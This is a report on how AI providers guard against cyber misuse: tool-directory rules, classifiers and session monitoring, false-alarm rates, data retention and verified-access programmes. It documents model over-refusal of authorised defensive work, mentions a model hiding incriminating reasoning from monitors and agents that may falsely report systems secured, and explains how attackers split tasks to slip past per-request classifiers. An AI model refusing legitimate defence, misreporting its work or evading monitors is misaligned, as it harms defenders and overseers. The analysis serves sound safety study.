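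Many of the directory's rules protect Claude's users from badly made or manipulative tools. Anthropic tells developers that descriptions must match what tools do and can't contain hidden instructions, and that a single tool can't both read and change data. Every tool also needs a risk label, which MCP itself leaves optional. Anthropic says missing labels cause 30% of rejections, so developers have a practical reason to supply them.

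Anthropic refuses to list servers that transfer money, generate images or video with AI models, or mainly serve advertisements, unless it has given written permission. Security-testing tools are not among these exclusions. Listed software must not "facilitate violation" of the Usage Policy, but almost any scanner could do that if misused, so reviewers have to decide how broadly to read the phrase. Another rule requires developers to verify that they own or control the domains and endpoints their software connects to. Taken literally, it would exclude a scanner that contacts its customers' machines, although the rule seems to be aimed at developers who present someone else's service as their own.

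A port scanner would be accurately labeled "read-only", so Claude could run one listed in the directory without asking the user to confirm each call, depending on the settings. Anthropic could fix this by requiring confirmation whenever a listed tool probes a system chosen by the user, whatever the tool's label.

### What delisting achieves

A delisted server would disappear from the catalogue and from Claude's suggestions during a conversation. This matters because most honest users will never look for a server anywhere else. If a developer turns a popular tool malicious, delisting it should reduce the number of new victims, though users who have already connected may also need a warning.

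An attacker loses very little if a server isn't listed in Anthropic's directory. Anyone who has the server's web address can still add it to Claude as a custom connector, and it runs on the same infrastructure as a listed one. Anthropic accepts local servers in the directory only as part of a larger plugin, so a typical open-source attack tool that runs on the user's machine may never have been listed.

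Delisting works better inside organisations that control what their staff can add. On Claude's Team plan, members without permission to enable a connector can only ask the organisation's owners to enable it. An employer that approves only reviewed servers can then withdraw its approval when a server is removed from the directory.

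## How model providers monitor tool calls, and whom they block by mistake

An attacker who connects an unlisted tool to a commercial model still must send the work through that model, so the provider can examine the tool calls even if it has never reviewed the tool.

### What reaches the provider

When the administrator asks for a scan of 203.0.113.10, the provider receives the request, the scanner's description, the inputs the model chose and the list of open ports the scan returned. If the agent writes its own scanner, the provider receives the code.

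A model provider sees each tool call and its result, but not what the server did in between or what the user later did with the result. It also can't see what the user sends to another company's model. The attacker who broke into more than 600 network devices in early 2026 used at least two commercial AI services, so each provider probably saw only part of the plan.

A provider may have less access to conversations when it sells a model through another company. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, retained conversations stay with Amazon when customers use Anthropic's most capable models through Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting AI models. Anthropic also tells applicants for verified access that Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags.

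### From one request to linked accounts

The fastest checks examine each request as it arrives. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are Claude models prompted or trained to recognise specific kinds of violation. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to write malware, Anthropic can steer the model's answer with added instructions or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it.

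Checking everything this way is expensive because the classifiers must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The trade publication SC Media reports that Claude Fable 5 has a two-stage check. The first stage screens the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for signs of misuse. A classifier then makes the final decision on anything flagged. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

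Monitoring a whole session also shows the order of events, so a login with a valid password stands out if the agent has just found that password on a machine it scanned. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was developing signals for agents that carry out many steps alone, decide for themselves where to go next or work through MCP servers.

OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra, including in customers' sessions, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that this takes significant computing power. The monitor is meant to detect a misaligned model, but a criminal user can cause the same tool calls. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. A monitor that depends on that reasoning may therefore catch less than one that tracks the agent's actions.

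Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to monitor for potentially harmful cyber activity, because people couldn't read everything that every account has done. A model summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for behaviour that looks like a violation only across several interactions. Anthropic can then warn the customer or close the account.

The widest checks compare accounts with each other. Anthropic's threat intelligence staff look for unusual spikes in activity and compare the company's records with outside evidence, such as industry reports and open-source code. These comparisons can expose a campaign run from several accounts.

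Providers can also use what they learn about an account to change how the model handles later requests. OpenAI trained Astra to be able to refuse a broader range of dual-use work from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This lets OpenAI restrict suspected users without closing their accounts, but an honest tester flagged by mistake will find the model less useful.

### Why divided tasks delay detection

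If a classifier that judges each request separately were strict enough to block the routine-looking tasks GTG-1002 gave Claude, it would also block legitimate requests from administrators. Activity across a session or account provides better evidence, but that evidence accumulates only while the attack is under way.

If an agent scans a network, tries a stolen password on twenty machines and then copies a database, a session monitor might intervene during the password attempts. By the time the copying makes the attack obvious, the victim has lost the data. An overnight summary of the day's activity would come too late, and comparing several accounts usually takes longer. Anthropic needed ten days to map GTG-1002's operation.

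Some attacks end much sooner. The credential theft that Google reported in September took under six hours. A reviewer who opened such a case the next morning would be too late to prevent the theft, but could still close the account and warn the victims to change their passwords.

Anthropic therefore still blocks some work at the first request, and Guru and colleagues give ransomware development and mass data theft as examples. The company gains little by waiting for more context, which would rarely make such requests acceptable.

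### Why most alarms are false

Attacks make up a tiny share of what people do with AI agents, which limits what even a good detector can achieve. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

A hypothetical provider has 10 million sessions and 10 million accounts, and 1,000 of each are malicious. Its session detector catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. A stricter test, which judges whole accounts, catches 80% of the malicious accounts but wrongly flags only 0.01% of the honest ones.

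| | Session detector | Stricter account test |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious and flagged | 950 | 800 |
| Malicious but missed | 50 | 200 |
| Honest but flagged | 99,990 | About 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.9% | 44% |

More than 99% of the session detector's alarms are false. Honest sessions outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

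Automatic blocking can still make sense at this level if each mistake does little harm. The detector interrupts one legitimate session in a hundred and stops most of the attacks. That trade-off may be good if the user only has to accept an answer from a weaker model, but it is much worse if the block stops an agent halfway through removing an intruder from a hospital's network.

Human review of every session alarm would be impractical. At ten minutes each, the 100,940 alarms would take about 16,800 hours, or a year's work for eight people. Reviewing the account test's 1,800 alarms would take 300 hours, which is practical, but that test misses four times as many attackers as the session test.

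Neither test is good enough for automatic bans. Bans based on the account test would close about 1,000 honest accounts along with 800 malicious ones. The provider needs more evidence before banning an account, such as a human review of the record or an explanation from the customer.

Running both tests one after the other probably removes fewer false alarms than it would if their mistakes were unrelated, because both can flag a penetration tester's requests as an attacker's. The 1% error rate is also an average over all honest sessions. If 1% of those sessions involve security work, a detector could have that error rate while flagging every security session and no other honest ones.

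### What the published figures measure

To do this calculation for a real classifier, an outsider would need to know what share of legitimate work it flags. Many of the figures Anthropic has published for its 2026 cyber classifiers count blocks without separating correct ones from mistaken ones.

When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic said its safeguards handed work to the older model in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to the trade magazine CSO. That figure covers biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity. If the rate were exactly 5% and attacks were as rare as in the example, the safeguards would interrupt 500,000 sessions, and at most 1,000 of those would be malicious.

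In its system card for Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic said that the model produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. For Fable 5.2, in November, Pogorelec reports that early testing showed about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Since most blocked users are probably honest, a fall of that size almost certainly means that many more honest users can work without interruption, though it doesn't show how many are still blocked.

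A published false-positive rate could also be misleadingly low. Anthropic's system card defines a false positive as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block". Fable is meant to block penetration testing, so refusing to help a hired tester would not count as a false positive, even though the tester's employer would consider it a mistake.

A coding benchmark provides clearer evidence that safeguards interrupt legitimate work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so any difference in their scores should come from those safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Fable's cyber safeguards lowered its score by 5.1 points, and paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the tasks involved no cybersecurity. The safeguards may have interrupted more tasks than the drop in score suggests, because an older model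 took over the interrupted tasks and could still have solved some of them.

Reducing missed misuse can increase mistaken refusals, and vice versa. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, but it also refused more legitimate ones.

Detection figures can be narrow too. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that in July, a new Fable 5 classifier blocked one technique for bypassing the safeguards in over 99% of cases. Blocking it mattered because the technique had prompted US export controls on the model, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks in general the classifier would catch.

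OpenAI tested Astra for both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, and its system card reports that Astra did better than earlier models on both. The tests use deliberately difficult conversations and leave out the separate safeguards that run in production. OpenAI warns that the tests' error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

Companies can measure such rates on real traffic, as Anthropic did for the classifier that reviews commands in Claude Code. An equivalent rate for security professionals' requests to Fable would be much more informative than a count of blocks.

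### Defenders who could not get help

The most detailed measurement of refusals comes from a competition in which student teams defended computer systems against professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the event, all for authorised defence, and found that the models refused 12.2% of them.

The models most often refused the tasks closest to an attack. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (closing off ways into a system), 34.3% with malware analysis, 22.7% with vulnerability assessment and 18.9% with incident response. They refused no requests about reading logs.

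The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. But a list of such words predicted individual refusals only slightly better than chance, while a numerical representation of a prompt's whole meaning predicted them well. The models seem to have reacted to how closely a request resembled harmful material, which is a poor basis for refusal in a field where defenders study attacks.

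Telling the models about the competition made refusals more likely. The models refused students who said they were defenders or had authorization 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the others. Those students may have been asking about more sensitive tasks, so the researchers also resubmitted the refused prompts without the statements. The group's refusal rate fell to 13.7%. GTG-1002's operators also claimed to be doing defensive testing, so a model has good reason to give such claims little weight, but treating them as a sign of guilt goes too far.

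These results are a poor estimate of refusals in late 2026. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all released in 2024, and their totals include vague answers as well as outright refusals. They also measured the models' own behaviour, whereas many of the newer blocks come from separate classifiers. The pattern across tasks probably remains relevant, because those classifiers must also distinguish malware analysis from malware development.

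Reports from 2026 suggest that it does. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in early tests Fable 5 switched to the older model even for routine incident response and basic forensic work. His experience is compatible with the launch figure of under 5% of sessions, since few sessions involve incident response.

Claude Code refused to explain a piece of malware to the researcher who writes the newsletter AppSec Santa. The malware searched victims' computers for login tokens belonging to AI coding assistants, including Claude Code. Three and a half hours later, Anthropic approved the researcher for verified access, and the model then answered essentially the same question. The researcher still considered the original block correct. The wait was reasonable for someone writing a newsletter but would be long during a live intrusion.

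Some customers have not had this option. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the code editor Cursor's forum, a developer of security software complained that most prompts to Opus 4.8 through Cursor were blocked. Anthropic had told the developer to apply through Cursor, which replied that it was still working on verification and would offer it to Enterprise customers first.

A refusal can be harder to handle when the user is an agent rather than a person, who can rephrase the question or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might fail silently and report that it has secured a system that is still exposed.

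*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post for Cisco's threat research group Talos, is named after the time defenders lose when safeguards interrupt legitimate work. Its main example is Hugging Face's investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help with the forensic analysis, so staff switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which delayed their response. Bianco points out that most organisations lack the skills to switch that quickly, and recommends that they track how often their models refuse.

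Bianco also argues that the tradeoff is getting worse for defenders, because safeguards have tightened while open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability. Attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse. This is a good argument for letting defenders use strong models with fewer restrictions, but a weaker one for removing the safeguards for everyone, since many of the attackers Anthropic caught in 2026 were still using Claude.

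### How the providers respond

Anthropic concedes much of the complaint. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, the company called Fable 5's safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal" and said it had deliberately made them cautious. It kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because that model was better at cyberattacks. A provider that is unsure how well its classifier works has reason to start with a strict one for a strong new model and loosen it later, because it can't undo an attack that the classifier misses.

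The company also argues that users can still get a useful answer when Fable declines. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, is capable, although Anthropic judged it much weaker at cybersecurity than Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos series. The fallback wouldn't have helped the Cursor developer, who was already using Opus 4.8 when the blocks occurred.

Users can at least see the handover to Opus. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes an additional safeguard, aimed at people developing advanced AI models, that would have weakened Fable's answers without the user's knowledge. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours. Visible blocks are much better for security work, since an analyst who doesn't know an answer has been weakened may trust it and miss an intruder.

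OpenAI also restricts its strongest model and makes exceptions. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, and that it would allow advanced security work first for a group of testers and then through Daybreak, its verified-access programme.

Anthropic's help pages also warn that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, so defenders can at least plan around that limit.

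### Thirty days of stored conversations

A provider can compare today's session with last week's only if it has a record of last week's. Many business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their requests and outputs. Classifiers can still check these customers' sessions, but the provider cannot go back later to look for a pattern.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its Mythos-class models, which include the Fable models, even for customers with zero data retention. It gave state espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. The rule did not affect consumer accounts, which already had data retention.

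By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access goes into a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

A false alarm can waste an honest customer's time and reduce their privacy, because staff may read flagged conversations and keep them for longer. Security professionals are especially likely to trigger a flag, and their conversations can be unusually sensitive. A penetration tester's session might contain a bank's internal addresses, working passwords and a list of flaws the bank hasn't fixed yet.

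Banks, law firms and drug companies have further reasons to object. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that adding a supplier that stores sensitive data can oblige a company to notify its customers and rewrite contracts. Rules may also limit who can read legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raises the prospect of "potential government visibility" into monitored data.

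The 30-day limit is also a compromise for detection, because an intruder can work in a network for months. Unless early activity is flagged, the provider will have deleted the records of it before the operation's purpose becomes clear.

### Monitoring data that the customer holds

In August, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's policy of requiring data logs. Anthropic then announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Both systems let software look for patterns across many interactions without giving the provider's staff access to the conversations.

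| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Who reviews a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero data retention | The provider keeps none | The provider's staff have no stored conversation to review |
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic or, on some platforms, the cloud company | Approved Anthropic reviewers, where the platform supports it |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | On the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under keys that the customer controls | The customer; OpenAI sees only the type and severity of the alert |
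| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer; no review by Anthropic staff is required |

According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), after an alert OpenAI can use the limited signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with its own records and choose which of them to share if it appeals. This protects confidentiality, but OpenAI may have to judge an ambiguous case without reading the content. A tester who appeals might need to reveal a client's name to prove that the work was legitimate.

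Anthropic's system analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop attack capabilities and the use of stolen credentials. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, though customers pay their cloud company for storage. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including Wells Fargo. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the bank's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

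OpenAI planned to begin its rollout in September, and Anthropic planned to make its system broadly available later in the autumn. In the meantime, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1. It presumably accepted weaker detection for those customers because it considered them unlikely attackers.

When the customer is a bank, it makes sense to send alerts to the bank itself. The most likely problems are a stolen login or a dishonest employee, and the bank's security team knows who was on duty and which tests it had approved, so it can clear many false alarms faster than Anthropic could. But if the customer were a front company run by attackers, the alerts would go to the attackers. Providers therefore need to be careful about who qualifies, and OpenAI's practice of keeping a limited signal for itself is a useful safeguard.

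Detecting misuse across customers remains difficult. Neither company explains in its announcement how its software would connect activity in one customer's storage with activity in another's. If an intruder used stolen logins from three banks in one campaign, each bank's security team might receive an alert about only a small part of it.

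## Verified access for security professionals

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP) and OpenAI's Daybreak are verified-access programmes for security professionals, whose requests can look exactly like an intruder's. Members get looser safeguards, a stronger model or both, depending on their level of approval.

### How the programmes grew

OpenAI moved first, launching a pilot in February 2026 that was the predecessor to Daybreak. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the pilot as an "identity and trust-based framework". Individuals could verify their identity automatically and get fewer refusals, while teams that needed more permissive models had to request an invitation.

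On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model for cybersecurity at the time, but withheld it from the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026), through Project Glasswing so that they could find flaws in their own software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls Glasswing a "differential access program", meaning that chosen groups get a capability that others do not.

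The CVP followed in mid-April. It was free and anyone could apply, but it only loosened the safeguards on Claude's public models. In the same week, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse security work less often, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to its own programme. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

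The two companies' approaches have since converged. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June, and in October it moved Glasswing's members into an expanded CVP that includes Mythos at every level. A lone researcher can now use Mythos for defensive work after an identity check. OpenAI divided Daybreak into two levels, Blue and Red, in August. On November 5, it released GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest security model, only to selected Red customers, much as Anthropic limited access in April.

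### What each level requires

Anthropic's three tiers differ in the work they allow. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing, attack tools and exploit development. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and the US government takes part in its reviews. At OpenAI, Blue covers defensive work and Red adds authorised attacks.

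| Level | Who can apply | Approved users | Target review time | Main login and key rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on a paid plan | No default limit | Two days | A second login factor; API keys that last no more than seven days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer | Phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing traffic, background checks |
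| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans | Up to 25 | None | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults on an eligible paid plan, and organisations | No published limit | None published | For individuals, a physical security key and no password login |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations, usually through an OpenAI account representative | No published limit | None published | Single sign-on; for GPT-6 Cyber through the API, a list of permitted network addresses |

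Anthropic verifies individuals by asking for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. It asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. According to *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI may ask an organisation to complete a business check with Persona, an outside verification company, before making its own assessment.

Anthropic asks for further evidence before it grants Red Team Access. An in-house team must name its lead and show proof of a working security programme, such as a current security certificate or a paid bug-bounty programme that has run for a year. The team must also provide evidence of its testers' experience, such as certificates, published research or a redacted report. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

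From December 15, 2026, Anthropic's Defense Access will require a phishing-resistant login method and will no longer allow API keys. Anthropic's guide requires applicants for the upper tiers to confirm that they replace API keys every seven days, but its setup instructions tell them to turn API keys off.

For most OpenAI customers, approval takes effect only after an administrator switches Daybreak on for particular users or projects. Someone who signs in to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through ChatGPT must then also switch it on before making a request. This keeps the looser safeguards away from employees who don't need them. Anthropic's Enterprise and API customers also assign access to particular groups, but on its Team plan approval applies to everyone in the organisation, including people who do no security work.

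Some activities stay banned at every access level. Anthropic's list includes extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and election interference. OpenAI may refuse requests even from Red customers.

### How much each level opens

Both companies have published tests of their access levels. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of 50 cybersecurity tasks. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

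OpenAI tested its models on sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. Poireault (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95%.

These results suggest that the lower levels mainly correct mistaken blocks on defensive work. These levels give an intruder fairly little extra help with an attack, so it makes sense for Anthropic to aim to decide within two days. A wrong decision at the upper levels could do far more damage.

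### Three applicants

A bug-bounty hunter who works alone can apply for Defense Access with a passport, a phone and a paid Claude subscription. Anthropic counts independent bounty work as internal use, so the hunter needs no further approval as long as they follow the rules of each bounty programme.

OpenAI asks the same person to set up at least two secure sign-in methods, including a physical FIDO2 key, a small device that proves the login is happening on the genuine site. It then disables password login and ordinary email recovery. OpenAI warns that someone who loses all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may also lose the account. This risk is real but reasonable for an account with looser safeguards.

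Neither company lets an individual apply for the upper level. The hunter can use Mythos to check whether a flaw is real but not to develop a full exploit, even though an exploit could show the software's owner how serious the flaw is. With Blue, the hunter can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards.

The old Cyber Verification Program (CVP) was more generous about penetration testing. In a September email to an approved company, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it would no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming or bug-bounty work by default. Companies now need Red Team Access to get help with penetration testing. Members who joined under the old rules keep their access to the models they already used.

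The next applicant is a two-person testing firm that has been in business for 18 months. If both partners hold recognised certificates and can document recent client work, they can use Anthropic's route for small firms. If only one is certified, the firm can offer other proof in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. This alternative is sensible because finding a real flaw is at least as good a sign of competence as passing an exam.

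The firm must also confirm that it runs background checks, which in this case means two business partners checking each other. It needs company-controlled devices and restrictions on outgoing traffic. A large testing firm probably has these already, but a small one may have to buy equipment and change how it works.

Even then, Red Team Access covers only work on the firm's own systems. To test a client's systems, the firm needs a second approval, for a managed service, and that review takes about a week. Its staff must run the model themselves and review the finished report before the client receives it. The first review has a two-week target, so the firm would wait at least three weeks if both reviews were on time. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are running late because of high demand.

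OpenAI's rules are harder for this firm to meet. Daybreak allows users to test someone else's system with the owner's explicit permission, but the onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services", which is what the firm sells. This seems to mean that a company can test a supplier's system for its own purposes, while a firm that sells tests must go through the separate Daybreak Partner Program. OpenAI's usage policy permits contracted penetration tests, but an ordinary Red approval doesn't seem to be enough to run them for paying clients.

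A hospital's security team has the easiest case if it applies before an emergency. Anthropic recommends Defense Access for most operators of critical infrastructure, and the hospital can add as many security staff as it needs. A two-day wait is too long for a team that first discovers the blocks while ransomware is spreading. Any automated script that uses an API key will also need a new way to log in by mid-December. Anthropic suggests giving scripts short-lived credentials after they prove their identity to the organization's existing login service.

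Changes to workspace access in Daybreak Blue can take about ten minutes to take effect, so the administrator's team should test the switches in advance. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Poireault that Blue closes the gap that had left Hugging Face's staff without a leading commercial model during their investigation. It does so only partly, because Blue users still face standard safeguards on Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model.

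A hospital that wants a penetration test of its network will probably hire an outside firm. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply for verified access. The hospital may therefore get AI help with the test only if the small local firm it hires can pass the review.

### Access through other companies

Verification is less useful when the approved company isn't the one using the model. An intruder might subscribe to a scanner built by an approved security company, and the check on that company wouldn't cover the intruder.

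Anthropic therefore approves each product separately. It accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. It can remove participants from the programme for serving customers without approval. OpenAI bars any customer-facing use of Daybreak and directs companies seeking such use to the partner programme.

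Customers who reach a model through another company's platform have fewer options. A coding tool can offer Anthropic's Defense and Red Team tiers only if it supports the CVP, so the Cursor customer whose requests Opus 4.8 kept blocking had nowhere to apply. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic currently limits the CVP to organisations exempt from its data retention rules. OpenAI offers Daybreak on Bedrock through a separate approval, but its guide lists only GPT-5.6 models there.

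Such limits make sense because a provider may see less of what customers do on another company's platform, as OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) points out. But the limits also mean that two hospitals with equally good security teams can get different help because they bought the model from different companies.

### The case for giving defenders a head start

The main argument for differential access is that attackers will soon get similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. That would end the defenders' head start between December 2026 and June 2027.

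A head start of a few months could still have lasting benefits, because once a software company fixes a flaw and its customers install the update, no attacker can exploit it, whichever model they use. It is therefore reasonable to start with companies whose software runs on millions of other people's machines. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

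OpenAI argues instead that the risk depends on the user as well as the model. If a company can distinguish a hospital from a criminal, it doesn't have to give both the same weakened tool. OpenAI also wrote in April that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that access should depend on clear, objective criteria.

Defenders can also benefit from a strong model without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from a malicious user who can steer the model. A product that returns only a suggested patch or an alert gives that user less opportunity to misuse the model. Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, has used Mythos 5 in this way since August.

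This approach can bring Mythos to many customers who would never qualify for Red Team Access. It still carries risk, because a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker. Anthropic says the product scans code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source program into their own repository. An attacker could then learn about a flaw that other users of the program haven't yet fixed, although turning it into a working attack would still take some effort.

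### Many flaws found, few known fixes

According to Anthropic figures reported by The Hacker News, Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, plus 5,500 in scans of open-source software up to October. Testers rated more than 33,000 of these as high or critical severity. The partner figures come from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher.

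The evidence on repairs is much less impressive. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyses Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws it discloses. On November 2 the ledger had 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since early September, the ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, called the result a "staggering failure".

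That verdict is too harsh, because fixes are slow to appear in the ledger, and it probably misses many repairs that Glasswing partners made to their private code. Garrity's own search found 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. But even if the real number of fixes were ten times the number recorded, most of the findings in the ledger would still be open.

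Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws, and he doubts that the rest are much use to them. But the number could be low either because the flaws were unimportant or because defenders fixed them in time, which was the purpose of the programme.

Anthropic accepts the broader criticism. When it launched a new programme for infrastructure and open-source software in October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. In June, it had already identified checking, reporting and patching flaws as the bottleneck. Finding flaws early does little good if others can find the same ones with their own models before anyone repairs them.

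Results are better when the software's owner has staff ready to respond. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla began fixing them soon after receiving the reports. The model also turned 948 known Linux flaws into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore has good reason to offer the model to defenders and to choose those defenders carefully.

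### Who gets left out

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations by June. The CVP should reach far more people, but its upper tiers favour organisations that already have certificates, managed devices and staff to complete the application.

This bias against small firms harms security as well as fairness. Small firms often test small clients, which have few other ways to find their weaknesses. Lower standards of proof would let in more of these firms but also make it easier for an intruder to pose as one. A safer solution would be for an accreditation body to vouch for small testers and lend them equipment that meets the security rules.

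Open-source maintainers can get Defense Access as individuals, and both companies offer help that doesn't require the higher access levels. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security and offers projects free scans. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to cyber defence when it launched its pilot in February, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* now advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders.

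Credits and scans don't give maintainers time to fix vulnerabilities. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Each rejected report took up maintainers' time, and on many such projects the maintainers are volunteers. Anthropic could help more by checking reports thoroughly before sending them and including a tested patch.

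An honest foreign security firm could be refused access because of the country it works in, even with better paperwork. Anthropic's October guide says the company considers the applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone will divert the model's capabilities, and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

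The programmes admit foreign organisations. Those that joined Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. But these are among the best-connected applicants in the world, so their admission is weak evidence of how a small testing firm in a country that Anthropic considers risky would fare.

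### Private companies as gatekeepers

Access to models has become a competitive advantage for security companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that these companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and that AI developers now help decide which of them can use the best tools. Admission to the CVP is already worth publicising, and Lagonsin's *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (2026) is a news story devoted to one security company's acceptance.

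The developers also have a conflict of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell code scanners, and Anthropic decides which other security companies can build products on Mythos. No public evidence shows that either has turned down a competitor for commercial reasons, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell if they had.

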